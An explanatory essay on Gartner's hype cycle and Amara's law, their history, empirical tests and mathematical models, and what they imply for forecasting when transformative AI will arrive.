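# The Hype Cycle, Amara's Law and the Date of Transformative AI

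## What do the hype cycle and Amara's law say?

The hype cycle is a curve that describes how expectations of a new technology change over time. Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice on information technology, introduced it in 1995. On the curve, expectations climb steeply, collapse, and then partly recover as people find out what the technology is good for. Amara's law is the maxim that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American engineer and longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California.

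Both ideas developed in business forecasting, but people now also use them to argue about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In these arguments, people often cite the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. In both cases, investors lost a great deal of money on a technology that later reshaped daily life, so people who disagree about AI can cite the same history.

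### The five phases of the hype cycle

Jackie Fenn drew the curve soon after she joined Gartner as an analyst. She meant it for a single research note, but clients at conferences kept asking whether she would update it, and it became an annual publication. Gartner has since produced more than a hundred different charts, covering nearly 2,000 technologies. Time runs along the bottom of each chart and expectations run up the side. Every technology is a dot on the same curve.

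A technology enters the hype cycle at the *innovation trigger*, when a breakthrough or prototype attracts press coverage, often before a usable product exists. Publicity then raises it to the *peak of inflated expectations*, where a few companies report successes, many more have failures, and most are still only watching. As trials keep disappointing, interest fades and the technology falls into the *trough of disillusionment*. Some suppliers fail, and investors back the rest only if their products improve enough to satisfy early customers. On the *slope of enlightenment*, second- and third-generation products appear, more firms fund pilot projects, and the benefits become easier to describe. The curve ends at the *plateau of productivity*, where mainstream use takes off and buyers have established criteria for judging suppliers.

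Fenn took the idea of a journey through named stages from John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress*. She also drew on economists' theories of long waves of boom and slump. Unlike those waves, her curve doesn't repeat. It rises, falls, rises again and flattens out, so "cycle" is a slightly odd name for it.

The shape is really two curves joined together. On the left is a bell curve of enthusiasm, which publicity pushes up and disappointment pulls down. On the right is an S-curve of performance: a technology improves slowly at first, then steadily, and finally with diminishing returns. The trough sits where the falling bell meets the rising S. This means that the height of the line changes its meaning about halfway along. Near the peak it tracks what people hope for, and near the plateau it has much more to do with how well the thing works. Anyone who wants to read a date for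 AI off the chart has to decide which of the two they are reading. (Gartner's analysts place the dots by debate and judgement, so there is no formula to settle the matter.)

Fenn designed the curve to help her clients decide when to buy a technology, not to predict whether it would one day change the whole economy. She meant it mainly as a warning against buying too early. Gartner tells clients with more appetite for risk that they may adopt a technology on its way up the curve, and conservative clients that they should usually wait until others have found the faults. Fenn also worried that a company might write off a technology in the trough and later find that its competitors had not.

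### Where Amara's law comes from

Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at his think tank, gives the usual wording of Amara's law: "We tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short ..."

The date Amara first said this is uncertain. People often give the year as 1978, and Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* prints that date beside the quotation but cites no speech or document. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, thinks the date is probably earlier. Ridley's newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* quotes Saffo's guess that the law first appeared in some report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. The Institute only opened in 1968, so a version from much before then would presumably date from Amara's earlier years at the Stanford Research Institute.

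Dated attributions go back less far, though at least to 20 August 2000, when a subscriber to an internet mailing list tried to clear up where the saying came from. The subscriber's message, *RE: Reintroduction* (altamira, 2000), contains two versions. One is about "change" in general. The other has the now-standard wording and comes from a passage about the internet by someone who calls Amara a colleague, but the archived message no longer shows where that passage first appeared. In June 2001, Richard Dalton of the Institute wrote to a newsletter writer who had credited the saying to Saffo. Dalton said the idea was Amara's, although people at the Institute disagreed about his exact words. Atkins (2001) passed this correction on to another mailing list in *Amara's law*. None of these accounts cites a text by Amara himself.

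This matters less because Amara made no great claim for the sentence. According to Saffo, he thought of it as a rule of thumb, found it rather obvious, and was uncomfortable when others attached his name to it. Saffo adds that vaguer versions of the idea go back to the early 1900s, and that the lag between expectation and spread was already a standard theme for Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* came out in the early 1960s. Saffo credits Amara with stating the idea crisply and linking it to business forecasting.

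A saying similar to Amara's law has a firm date. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people tend to overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was already repeating something he had heard. Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that used two years and ten years. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, traces it to the afterword of *The Road Ahead*.

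These sayings make slightly different claims, though people often quote them interchangeably. Licklider's maxim is about what people can get done, while Amara's is about the effect of a technology once it is in use. A forecaster could be right about what engineers will build in ten years and badly wrong about its effects. Licklider and Gates also specified numbers of years, but Amara did not, so anyone testing his claim must first decide how long the short run and the long run are.

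### Capability dates and impact dates

Licklider's "what can be done" corresponds to a *capability date*, the year in which a system can first do a given thing. Amara's "effect" corresponds to an *impact date*, the year in which the system's use has changed output, employment or daily life by some stated amount. *Diffusion*, the spread of a working technology through firms and households, happens between the two dates.

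The gap between a working invention and its widespread use can be long. Ridley notes that inventors had perfected the light bulb, the dynamo, the turbine and the electric motor by 1885, but electricity did not begin to transform factories until the early decades of the twentieth century. Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's main AI laboratory, gives GPS as a more recent example in an October 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (copy on bobmorris.biz). The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its forces could deliver munitions precisely. The programme repeatedly came close to cancellation in the 1980s, and the military first used it for that purpose in 1991, in the Gulf War. Some of those thirteen years were spent launching the satellites, so counting from 1978 overstates the delay between capability and use. Even so, the military accepted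 that GPS was useful only after several more successes following 1991. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) says that people generally underestimate how long adoption takes once someone has demonstrated that a technology can work.

*Amara's Law* (2026), a Digitopoly column on the economics behind the maxim, gives friction as the first reason for the delay. An organisation that wants a new tool has to get it through procurement, make it work with existing systems, train staff, and deal with people who like their current routines. Engineers in a laboratory see little of this. The column's best example is software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they chose one supplier, VideaHealth, because it offered a coloured overlay that they could show to patients. Their daily problem was that patients heard the diagnosis and went home without treatment, and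 the overlay helped persuade them to have the filling. VideaHealth learned this only by leaving the laboratory and talking to dentists.

On the same account, people underestimate the long run because once these frictions ease, thousands of firms experiment at once, copy what works, and build further products on top of it. Nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because no person or company had the knowledge to do so. Digitopoly argues that the largest effects of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will likewise come from how firms reorganise around them, which nobody can forecast in detail. This account offers a plausible mechanism for both halves of Amara's law. However, nearly all its examples are technologies that caught on, so they illustrate how a delay can arise but not how often a delay ends in success.

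The distinction affects how one should read predictions about AI. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. AGI is defined by ability, so a forecast of it gives a capability date, while a forecast of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, gives an impact date. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 may therefore agree with one who expects transformative AI in 2045. Both are offering an *AI timeline*, a forecast of when AI of some stated kind will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities over a range of years instead of a single date.

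Applying the hype cycle or Amara's law to a timeline means treating AI as one more case of a familiar kind. Forecasters call the set of past cases they start from a *reference class*, and the share of those cases that had a given outcome the *base rate*. If 40 out of 100 comparable technologies came into wide use, the base rate is 40 per cent. Forecasters start there because people plan badly when they think only about the details of the case in front of them. The essay *Planning Fallacy* explains that people who try to give a realistic estimate tend to picture everything going to plan, and that the real result is usually somewhat worse than their worst case. Its remedy is the "outside view", which means asking how similar projects turned out. But the essay recommends this mainly for personal plans and some small organisational ones, and specifically not for anything on the scale of the troubled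 Denver airport. AI is a much larger undertaking than an airport, and it is far from obvious which past technologies resemble it.

### Four things that "hype" can mean

People who talk about hype often conflate four quantities that can change independently. Someone who says AI is in a bubble may mean that forecasts are too bold, that investors have paid too much, that the systems do not work as well as people think, or that hardly anyone has found a use for them.

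| Quantity | Ways to measure it | Place in the hype cycle | Place in Amara's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Forecasts, surveys, press coverage | The vertical axis, and the whole of the bell curve | The forecast that turns out wrong |
| Money invested | Venture funding, share prices, spending on equipment | Part of the story of the trough, but not on the chart | None |
| Capability | Tests of what a system can do | The S-curve of performance | None |
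| Use or effect | Share of firms using it, output, employment | Mainstream use marks the plateau | The outcome that the forecast was about |

Expectations for digital music sank even while its capability and use were high. MP3 compression had made it practical to send songs over a network, and Napster, an early file-sharing service, had shown that millions of people wanted to do so. Yet there were no licences and no workable way to pay. Digitopoly observes that, with the music industry's revenues falling and lawsuits filling the news, an onlooker could reasonably have decided that digital music was overrated. Over the next two decades, streaming services reorganised how people find and pay for music.

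The hype cycle and Amara's law are different ideas, though many writers treat them as one. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) gives one as another name for the other, and Ridley writes of an "Amara hype cycle". Both begin with people expecting too much. The hype cycle then includes a collapse of expectations, which Amara's law doesn't need, since the law could hold for a technology that people overrated for ten years and then underrated for the next thirty. Gartner's plateau usually lies below the peak, and the curve doesn't require a technology's eventual effect to match what enthusiasts once promised, whereas Amara's law requires the effect to outgrow the forecast. Evidence that AI is following the hype cycle therefore doesn't show that its effects will be larger than people now think.

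The dispute about AI dates comes partly from which half of Amara's law people stress. Those who expect transformative AI late quote the half about overestimating the short run, while those who expect its eventual effects to be enormous quote the half about underestimating the long run. A person can hold both views. In his 2017 essay, as quoted in Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again, but were most likely underestimating it in the long term. He did not say how long that term would be.

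## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Some technologies follow the hype cycle, but probably only a minority do. There is less evidence than one might expect for such a famous chart. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, and most people who have tested the curve used those placements as their data.

### How Gartner places a technology

Every dot on a chart has an owner, usually the analyst who follows that technology. Whoever compiles the chart collects the dots and settles where each one goes. In interviews, Gartner analysts have described this as a long argument. One said that perhaps 50 or 60 analysts debate a chart, and that as many as 400 people had a say in some charts. They draw on financial forecasts, supplier briefings, conversations with clients, press coverage and occasionally Google Trends. One analyst called the final placement a "judgment call".

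Linden and Fenn (2003) explain in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* that each technology has its own vertical scale, so two dots at the same height can represent different amounts of hype. A specialised networking method at the top of its curve, for example, may have had far less publicity than video on demand had at the same height.

Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" in its 2003 guide but now calls it "expectations". Shi and Herniman (2023) criticise this ambiguity in their review of the research, *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*. The two can move in opposite directions, since a run of public failures makes a technology more visible while people expect less of it.

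Gartner's analysts also have a rule that a technology's dot should never move backwards. If they advance a technology too soon, they leave it in place and let the market catch up, because moving it back would mean admitting a mistake. Gartner sometimes breaks this rule. Edge AI, which runs on local devices, and cloud AI services both moved forward on the 2023 chart and back in 2024. A newer rule removes technologies after three years to make room for others. Some important technologies never appeared on the chart, including the smartphone, and Gartner now uses that omission as a warning to new recruits.

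These habits matter to anyone who uses the charts as data. Technologies will seem to advance more steadily than they really do if their dots can't move back. And if dots disappear after three years, nobody can follow a typical technology from trigger to plateau on one chart. A missing dot may then mean that the technology failed, that it succeeded, or that it reached the three-year limit.

The charts can also influence the markets they describe. One analyst said suppliers sometimes change their plans to fit a chart, and another had worked with large American banks that used the charts to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. If a technology attracts money after Gartner places it favourably, the placement itself may have caused some of the investment.

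### Speeds, the finish line and the exceptions

Linden and Fenn say a normal technology takes five to eight years to get through the hype cycle. A "fast-track" technology takes two to four, typically because it is simple, valuable and works with existing equipment. A "long-fuse" technology takes one or two decades, because it needs new science, new infrastructure, scarce skills or large changes in how firms work. Their examples of this last type include e-mail and the internet.

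Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at adoption by roughly 30 per cent of the technology's target audience. At the bottom of the slope of enlightenment, adoption is often well below 5 per cent. Whether a technology has reached 30 per cent depends heavily on who counts as the target audience, which Linden and Fenn say may grow or shrink along the way. Suppose a company first pitches a product to 100,000 firms and ends up selling it to 300 hospitals out of 1,000. It has reached 30 per cent of hospitals but only 0.3 per cent of the buyers it first had in mind, so analysts could disagree about whether the product has reached the plateau or failed.

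Gartner's own claims have become more cautious. In 2003 Linden and Fenn wrote that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. On its page for a Chinese-language report on AI, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), Gartner says in English that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, "but some fall off along the way", without saying how many.

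The 2003 guide already allowed for a good number of special cases:

| Special case | What happens | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | People adopt it without a peak or a trough | Instant messaging, text messaging |
| Phoenix | Enthusiasm and disillusionment keep alternating | Artificial intelligence, biometrics |
| Ghost | It basically works, but too few people want it | Video on demand, interactive television |
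| Extinct | It becomes obsolete before the plateau, usually because of a rival | Analogue high-definition television |
| Embedded | It survives only as a feature of other products | Push technology, which sends content to users automatically |
| Niche | It succeeds with a much smaller audience than people expected | Expert systems, virtual reality |

Some technologies fit several of these descriptions. Linden and Fenn list video on demand as both a ghost and a long-fuse technology, and streaming has since made it ordinary. They list AI as both a long-fuse technology and a phoenix, and put some of its 1980s techniques in the niche group. Each label may fairly describe what had happened by 2003, but a reader at the time could not have used any of them to predict what would happen next.

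A more basic problem is that Linden and Fenn say fast-track technologies go through the hype cycle in two to four years, but also say they bypass the peak and the trough. If a technology can go through the cycle without its two most distinctive phases, it is hard to see what would count as not going through it.

### What the tests found

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They looked more closely at three: tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each, they compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles and searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and urged the firm to use a mathematical model to place technologies on the curve.

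Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They suggest that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies mature, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve. The seven years of reports in Steinert's earlier paper are too short to follow long-fuse technologies to the end, and these probably include many energy technologies. The two papers therefore give better grounds for distrusting where Gartner places technologies on the curve than for saying that technologies never follow it.

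Researchers who measure public statements or press coverage have found more support for the first part of the curve. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements made about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. It found signs of a hype cycle in all three biofuel technologies it followed. Because the study measured what people said, it is evidence about how expectations rise and fall, but much weaker evidence about whether the fuels came into wide use. Shi and Herniman conclude that most empirical work on hype cycles stops at confirming that hype exists.

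Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked at a much broader set of technologies. In late 2016 he couldn't find a useful retrospective of the old charts, so he wrote one, which Machine Learning Times carried as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that people now take it for granted, "emergent computing" disappeared from view, and speech recognition, which had looked nearly ready, took decades longer.

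Mullany then reviewed all of Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, only a few developed as expected, according to a summary by TechRecipe. Another summary, *Worth Reading* (2020), reports that many died, some progressed while nobody was paying attention, and major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

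Mullany also offered a reason why the curve feels right. People think of the technologies they now use, remember that these were once overhyped, and conclude that this is how technologies develop, forgetting the ones that vanished. Drawing a rule from cases picked because they succeeded is called *selection bias*, and it is a particular danger here because the technologies we see around us are the ones that succeeded.

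The Economist extended Mullany's work in an August 2024 column called *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. Using Gartner's placements and its own calculations, it estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

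These two figures fit together if we assume that every technology that climbs out of the trough goes on to wide use. Out of 100 technologies, about 50 would enter the trough, of which 20 would recover and 30 would not. The other 50 would never have been in the trough. Some of those catch on without a crash, and others presumably fade early or have not reached the trough yet. On these numbers, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of later success.

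I would not lean on the exact figures, though.

TechRecipe's summary of Mullany lists cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that developed as expected. The Economist uses both as counterexamples: cloud computing because it grew in a nearly straight line with no bust, and 3D printing because the excitement about a printer in every home collapsed and has not returned. Home and industrial printers may well have developed differently, so the classification may depend on which of them "3D printing" refers to. But if two analyses of the same charts can classify the same technologies in opposite ways, an estimate of "a fifth" could easily have been a tenth or a third.

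The column acknowledges this problem and quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls the underlying material "vibe-based data". Gartner's placements can also conflict with publicly available data. For example, Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that venture investment in generative AI kept growing when Gartner's chart had led people to expect a trough.

Even allowing for large errors, the results from Mullany and The Economist do not support the idea that most technologies complete the cycle. Bias against the cycle is also unlikely to explain these results, since Gartner itself placed the technologies on it.

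### Why expectations might rise and crash

Booms and crashes in expectations still happen often enough to need an explanation. Experienced investors make the same mistake with one technology after another, which is hard to explain by gullibility alone. *Hype Cycle Dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which expectations can soar and collapse even though nobody behaves irrationally. The model requires only a delay between when an opinion goes out of date and when somebody notices.

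In the model, experts put their opinions of a new technology into a shared pool, and the more opinions the pool holds, the keener investors are to invest. Every opinion starts out enthusiastic. Other experts take opinions out and reread them one at a time, oldest first. If an opinion has been in the pool for less than a set time, it is still enthusiastic, and a new enthusiastic opinion replaces it. If it has been there longer, it has turned sceptical, because the technology's faults have had time to emerge, and it is removed for good.

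An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a crash. Suppose two new opinions arrive each week, experts reread ten a week, and an opinion turns sceptical after eight weeks.

1. At first the pool is small and experts get round to every opinion quickly. All of them are still enthusiastic and go back in, so the pool grows by two a week.
2. After 40 weeks the pool holds 80 opinions. At ten a week, an opinion that joins now will wait eight weeks, just long enough to turn sceptical.
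3. Nobody notices yet, because the experts are still working through older opinions that joined when the queue was shorter. The pool keeps growing for another eight weeks and peaks at 96.
4. The experts now reach the sceptical opinions, which all stand next to one another in the queue. Ten leave each week and only two arrive, so the pool shrinks by eight a week. By week 58 it is down to 16.

Enthusiasm took 48 weeks to build and ten to collapse. The size of the fall, 80 opinions, equals μT, where μ is the number of opinions that experts reread each week and T is the number of weeks an opinion takes to sour. Hashemi and colleagues compare the process to a Pythagorean cup, which has a hidden siphon. The cup fills gradually, but once the liquid rises above the top of the siphon, nearly all of it drains out.

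Hashemi and colleagues set out to explain only the part of the curve that comes from social behaviour, so the technology in their model never changes. They stop after one cycle, but if the same rules continued, enthusiasm would start to climb again. In the example, the opinions that remain in week 58 have all waited less than eight weeks, so they go back into the pool. A recovery in expectations is therefore not enough to show that a technology has improved. Showing this requires separate evidence about what it can do or how many people use it.

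The same paper considers how quickly an investor could tell that the peak has passed. A more sensitive alarm catches the turn earlier, before as much of the fall has happened, but it also goes off more often during harmless dips. Anyone who tries to identify the peak of a current boom faces this trade-off, and the right balance depends on how much they would lose from a false alarm compared with a late one.

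Other models produce a similar curve from different causes. In *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation, media attention amplifies expectations until they exceed what the technology can do. Disappointment then slows adoption for a while. Unlike in the opinion pool, improvements in the technology drive the recovery. The depth and timing of the disappointment depend heavily on how strongly the media react, how slowly people revise their expectations and how fast developers learn. The modellers have not yet fitted the simulation to data from a real industry.

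*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) adds the possibility that a technology's recovery depends on other technologies. In its simulations, each technology grows until it reaches a saturation point, but one that has stalled can start growing again when the technologies connected to it develop further. This matches some cases Linden and Fenn describe, such as smart cards, which were of little use until shops and offices had readers for them. In the simulations, the whole group stalled sooner and at a lower level when technologies grew fast but spread slowly than when they grew slowly but spread fast. Speeding up just one technology also lowered the group's overall development.

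*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) derives hype-like curves from how the impact of scientific research grows. It also remarks that people seem to have taken the hype cycle chart's popularity as proof that it was right, although researchers had made little progress in verifying it.

The models show that a boom and crash in expectations needs no special explanation each time it happens. But very different mechanisms can produce much the same shape, so forecasters can infer little from the shape about what caused a crash or how long a recovery will take. Expectations could return within months if they fell because opinions had gone stale, but might take twenty years to return, or never return, if they fell because the technology needs infrastructure that nobody has built.

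### Could the hype cycle turn out to be wrong?

Fenn calls the chart "a mirror held up to reality", not a prophecy or an invention, and says that booms and busts have occurred throughout recorded history, from tulips to railways. She also points out that a Gartner colleague used the curve in 1999 to predict the dot-com bust, which she regards as validation of it.

Her examples support the first half of the curve, the rise and fall. People do get carried away, and a forecaster who expects disappointment after a burst of excitement will often be right. But neither example is evidence for the second half, the recovery, which people rely on when they say that a technology in trouble will come back. The Dutch tulip craze of the 1630s was a boom and a bust with no plateau of productivity afterwards, and the 1999 forecast was also a forecast of a fall.

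The claim that most technologies go through all five phases of the hype cycle can be tested, and on the evidence from Mullany and The Economist it is probably wrong. It becomes hardly possible to disprove if it allows exceptions for technologies that turn out to be phoenixes, ghosts, extinct, embedded, niche or fast-track, because there is then a label for every outcome. The speeds have the same weakness. Together they cover most durations between two and twenty years, and Linden and Fenn admit that the most extreme fast runners are difficult to detect in advance. An analyst can always move a late technology from the normal group to the long-fuse group.

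The hype cycle could easily be restated as a prediction that can be proved wrong. A forecaster could list the technologies in advance, define each one's target audience, and predict that more than half of the technologies whose press coverage falls by half will reach 30 per cent of that audience within eight years. If half or fewer did, the prediction would be wrong, and reclassifying technologies afterwards would not change the result. The Economist's estimate suggests that the prediction would fail, although it used different measures.

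Linden and Fenn claimed less for the curve than many who now cite it. They called it a useful educational tool and advised firms choosing between technologies to use methods that rate the options against one another.

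## What does Amara's law predict when it is stated precisely?

Amara's law is even less specific than the hype cycle. It has no phases or endpoint, and Amara didn't specify a number of years. Writing the law as two curves makes it easier to see what accepting it commits people to and how much they have to supply themselves.

### Two curves that cross

When a technology is new, let F(t) be the effect people forecast it will have t years later, and let A(t) be its actual effect by then. "Effect" could mean output, jobs or hours saved, as long as F and A measure the same thing. Amara's law is then the claim that F is larger than A up to some moment, called the *crossing point*, and smaller than A afterwards.

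Suppose forecasters expect a new technology to add 10 units of effect every year. In reality it adds 5 units in its first three years, 10 in the next three, 20 in the three after that, and so on, doubling each time. The curves are:

F(t) = 10t

A(t) = 5(2^(t/3) − 1)

After three years, people expected an effect of 30 and got 5. The gap is widest at about year nine, when they expected roughly 90 and got roughly 35. The actual effect then catches up quickly and overtakes the forecast just before year 15. By year 21 it is 635, about three times the 210 people expected.

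If the growth doubles every two years instead of every three, the curves cross after about 8 years. If it still doubles every three years but forecasters expect 20 units a year, double the original forecast, the curves cross after nearly 19 years. Amara's law is true in all of these cases, but it doesn't specify the speed of growth or the size of the forecast, and the crossing point depends on both.

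### From effects to dates

To get dates out of the model, one picks a size of effect and compares the year in which people expected it with the year in which it came. The first example, with its three-year doubling, gives these results:

| Size of effect | Year people expected it | Year it came | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7.0 | 5 years too early |
| 50 | 5 | 10.4 | 5.4 years too early |
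| 100 | 10 | 13.2 | 3.2 years too early |
| 148 | 14.8 | 14.8 | None |
| 300 | 30 | 17.8 | 12.2 years too late |
| 1,000 | 100 | 23.0 | 77 years too late |

Amara's law implies that forecasts place near events too early and distant events too late. Someone who hears that an event such as transformative AI is ten years off and replies "Amara's law, so it will take longer" has assumed that the crossing point is more than ten years away. If the crossing point is only eight years away, the same law implies that the event will come sooner than forecast. Brooks (2017) remarks that an optimist and a pessimist can read the law differently, and on the two-curve model each is right about a different period.

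The example also shows how a sensible-looking correction can make a forecast worse. Around year 10, the forecasters see an effect of 50 arrive more than five years late. They might decide they were too optimistic in general and move their date for an effect of 300 from year 30 to year 35. But it arrives in year 17.8, only about seven years after the effect of 50. At year 10 the forecasters cannot use the missed dates alone to distinguish this technology from one about to stall for good, because both would have missed the same dates.

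### Why would people make both mistakes?

The most common explanation is that people expect linear change from things that compound. Saffo (2008), in *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation, blamed this for both errors, since expectations are linear but new technologies arrive in S-curves. The inventor and futurist Kurzweil, in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, blamed it only for the long-run error. He attributed the short-run error to forecasters leaving out necessary details.

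Kurzweil was right to look for a second cause, because straight-line thinking does not necessarily produce an overestimate. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 26 per cent a year, it doubles about every three years. A forecaster who knows the growth rate but forgets to compound it will add 26 each year. The forecast is correct after one year, at 126, but too low in every later year. By year ten the forecast is 360, and the true figure is about 1,000.

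Experiments confirm that people make this mistake. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described an imaginary epidemic to 227 students at Swiss universities, excluding those who studied subjects such as mathematics or physics. The epidemic began with 974 cases. Half the students were told that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and the other half were told the same rate as a doubling every three days. There would be about a million cases on day 30, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. For a slower epidemic, students given the doubling time were nearly right, with a median guess of 15,000 when the correct answer was about 13,000.

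Most of these students also believed that the other students would guess too low. An earlier analysis of the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, concludes that knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. The experiment is good evidence that people tend to underestimate compound growth. But these questions were all about day 30, so the answers could not show whether people expect too much at the start.

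Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, did find both errors together. In March 2020 they asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the previous five days. The guesses rose in almost a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. This is the pattern in Amara's law, although the participants were estimating the recent spread of a virus rather than the future effects of a technology.

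The two experiments probably gave different results because their straight lines passed through different points. The Swiss students started from a known number of cases and worked forwards. The Americans had presumably picked up some idea of the size of the outbreak from the news, and their line ran through the middle of the true curve. The forecast in the worked example resembles the Americans' line, since 10t joins the start of A to its value just before year 15. A forecaster who correctly pictures how important a technology will be in fifteen years, but assumes steady progress towards it, will expect too much at every earlier date and too little at every later one. On this account, the crossing point is the date the forecaster happened to be right about, and there is no reason for it to be the same from one technology to the next.

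A formula that Schonger and Sele attribute to Wagenaar and Sagaria makes the same point in a different way. If the true value is κ(1+ρ)^t, where κ is the starting value and ρ the growth rate, people behave as if it were ακ(1+ρ)^(βt). Here α, which is at least 1, measures how much they exaggerate the level, and β, which is at most 1, measures how much they slow down the growth. Setting the two expressions equal gives a crossing point of

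t = D × log₂(α) / (1 − β)

where D is the doubling time. Suppose D is three years, people exaggerate the level fourfold, and they imagine growth at 60 per cent of its true speed. The curves cross after 15 years. If people exaggerate only twofold, the answer is 7.5 years. If they exaggerate fourfold but imagine growth at 80 per cent of its true speed, it is 30. And if they do not exaggerate at all, α is 1 and there is no period of overestimation.

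Saffo's S-curves add a further complication because they flatten out. Suppose the effect in the worked example stops growing when it reaches 400, at about year 19. The straight-line forecast reaches 400 in year 40 and keeps rising, so people again expect too much from then on. Anyone who explains Amara's law by S-curves and straight lines therefore has to say both when the long run begins and when it ends.

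### Greenstein's explanation

In his June 2026 Digitopoly column on the law, the economist Shane Greenstein explains both errors without assuming that forecasters are bad at arithmetic. Forecasters first overlook friction, and later fail to foresee what firms build once they overcome it. Both errors arise, he argues, because the forecasters are technologists with a prototype in front of them, who think about the technology and hardly at all about the economy it is about to enter.

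Advanced Audio Coding (AAC), a successor to the MP3 music format, shows how the two stages connect. AAC had technical advantages, but firms also needed a manageable way to license its patents. Separate organisations pooled the patents, wrote standard terms, and collected and distributed the royalties. With the format and licences in place, Apple could build the iPod and iTunes on AAC, and these turned out to be a step towards streaming. A forecaster who looked only at file sizes and sound quality would have missed both the years of negotiation and the products it made possible.

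Forecasters can learn to foresee some frictions. The designers of Encarta, an encyclopedia on disc, studied shoppers and concluded that a parent would spend at most three minutes with the product before deciding whether to buy it, so they chose pictures, sounds and videos that would grab attention in the shop. The long-run error is harder to correct because, in Greenstein's view, the relevant knowledge does not yet exist in any one place. If he is right, forecasters who learn from experience should gradually stop overestimating the short run but continue to underestimate the long run, and crossing points should come earlier.

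Greenstein's account explains the delay in a technology's effect more convincingly than the effect's eventual size. Friction reliably makes the early effect smaller than a technologist expects. But an effect that nobody could foresee is not necessarily larger than the one people forecast. Greenstein says only that the long run "may well be great". Whether the long-run effect exceeds the forecast depends on how extravagant the forecast was, which his explanation does not limit.

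### Ridley's fifteen years

Ridley, unusually, puts a number on the crossing point. In his November 2017 column, he estimates that people expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years, too little over its first twenty, and about the right amount at fifteen. He supports this with a few historical cases but no measurements, and the cases fit the fifteen-year figure rather badly.

Ridley's account of the internet starts in 1984, when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* described a world of linked computers. He says this vision looked a bit overrated fifteen years later, when the dot-com bubble burst, but fifteen years is when forecasts are supposed to be about right. He also quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Krugman was looking only seven years ahead,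 and he underestimated the internet's effect.

The human genome project fits Ridley's account better. Politicians promised medical wonders when scientists released the first draft in 2000, critics called it hype ten years later, and by 2017 gene therapy and gene editing were starting to make headway against some diseases. But Kurzweil (2005) used the same project to illustrate the opposite short-run error, underestimation. Many sceptics had doubted that anyone could sequence the genome in fifteen years, and at year ten they thought events were proving them right, but the project finished on schedule. The two stories are compatible because Kurzweil's concerns a capability date and Ridley's concerns an impact date, but a single fifteen-year rule can't cover both.

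Ridley's older examples took longer. Richard Trevithick built the first steam locomotive in 1802, and by the time George Stephenson began building his own twelve years later, most people had given up on the idea. Electricity, his other older example, was similarly slow to transform factories. Ridley says that the crossing point is fifteen years "these days", so his number doesn't have to fit the older cases, but that leaves only the internet and the genome as evidence for it.

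It is also unclear what the fifteen years measure. In the column they seem to be the age of the technology. Reading notes by Zender quote a later version, from Ridley's book *How Innovation Works*, in which people "get it about right looking fifteen years ahead". Here the fifteen years run from the forecast to the date it concerns. The two measures are equal only for a forecast made on the day a technology appears. For a technology that is already twenty years old, the column's rule implies that people now expect too little of it, while the book's rule implies that they expect too much of it over the next five years.

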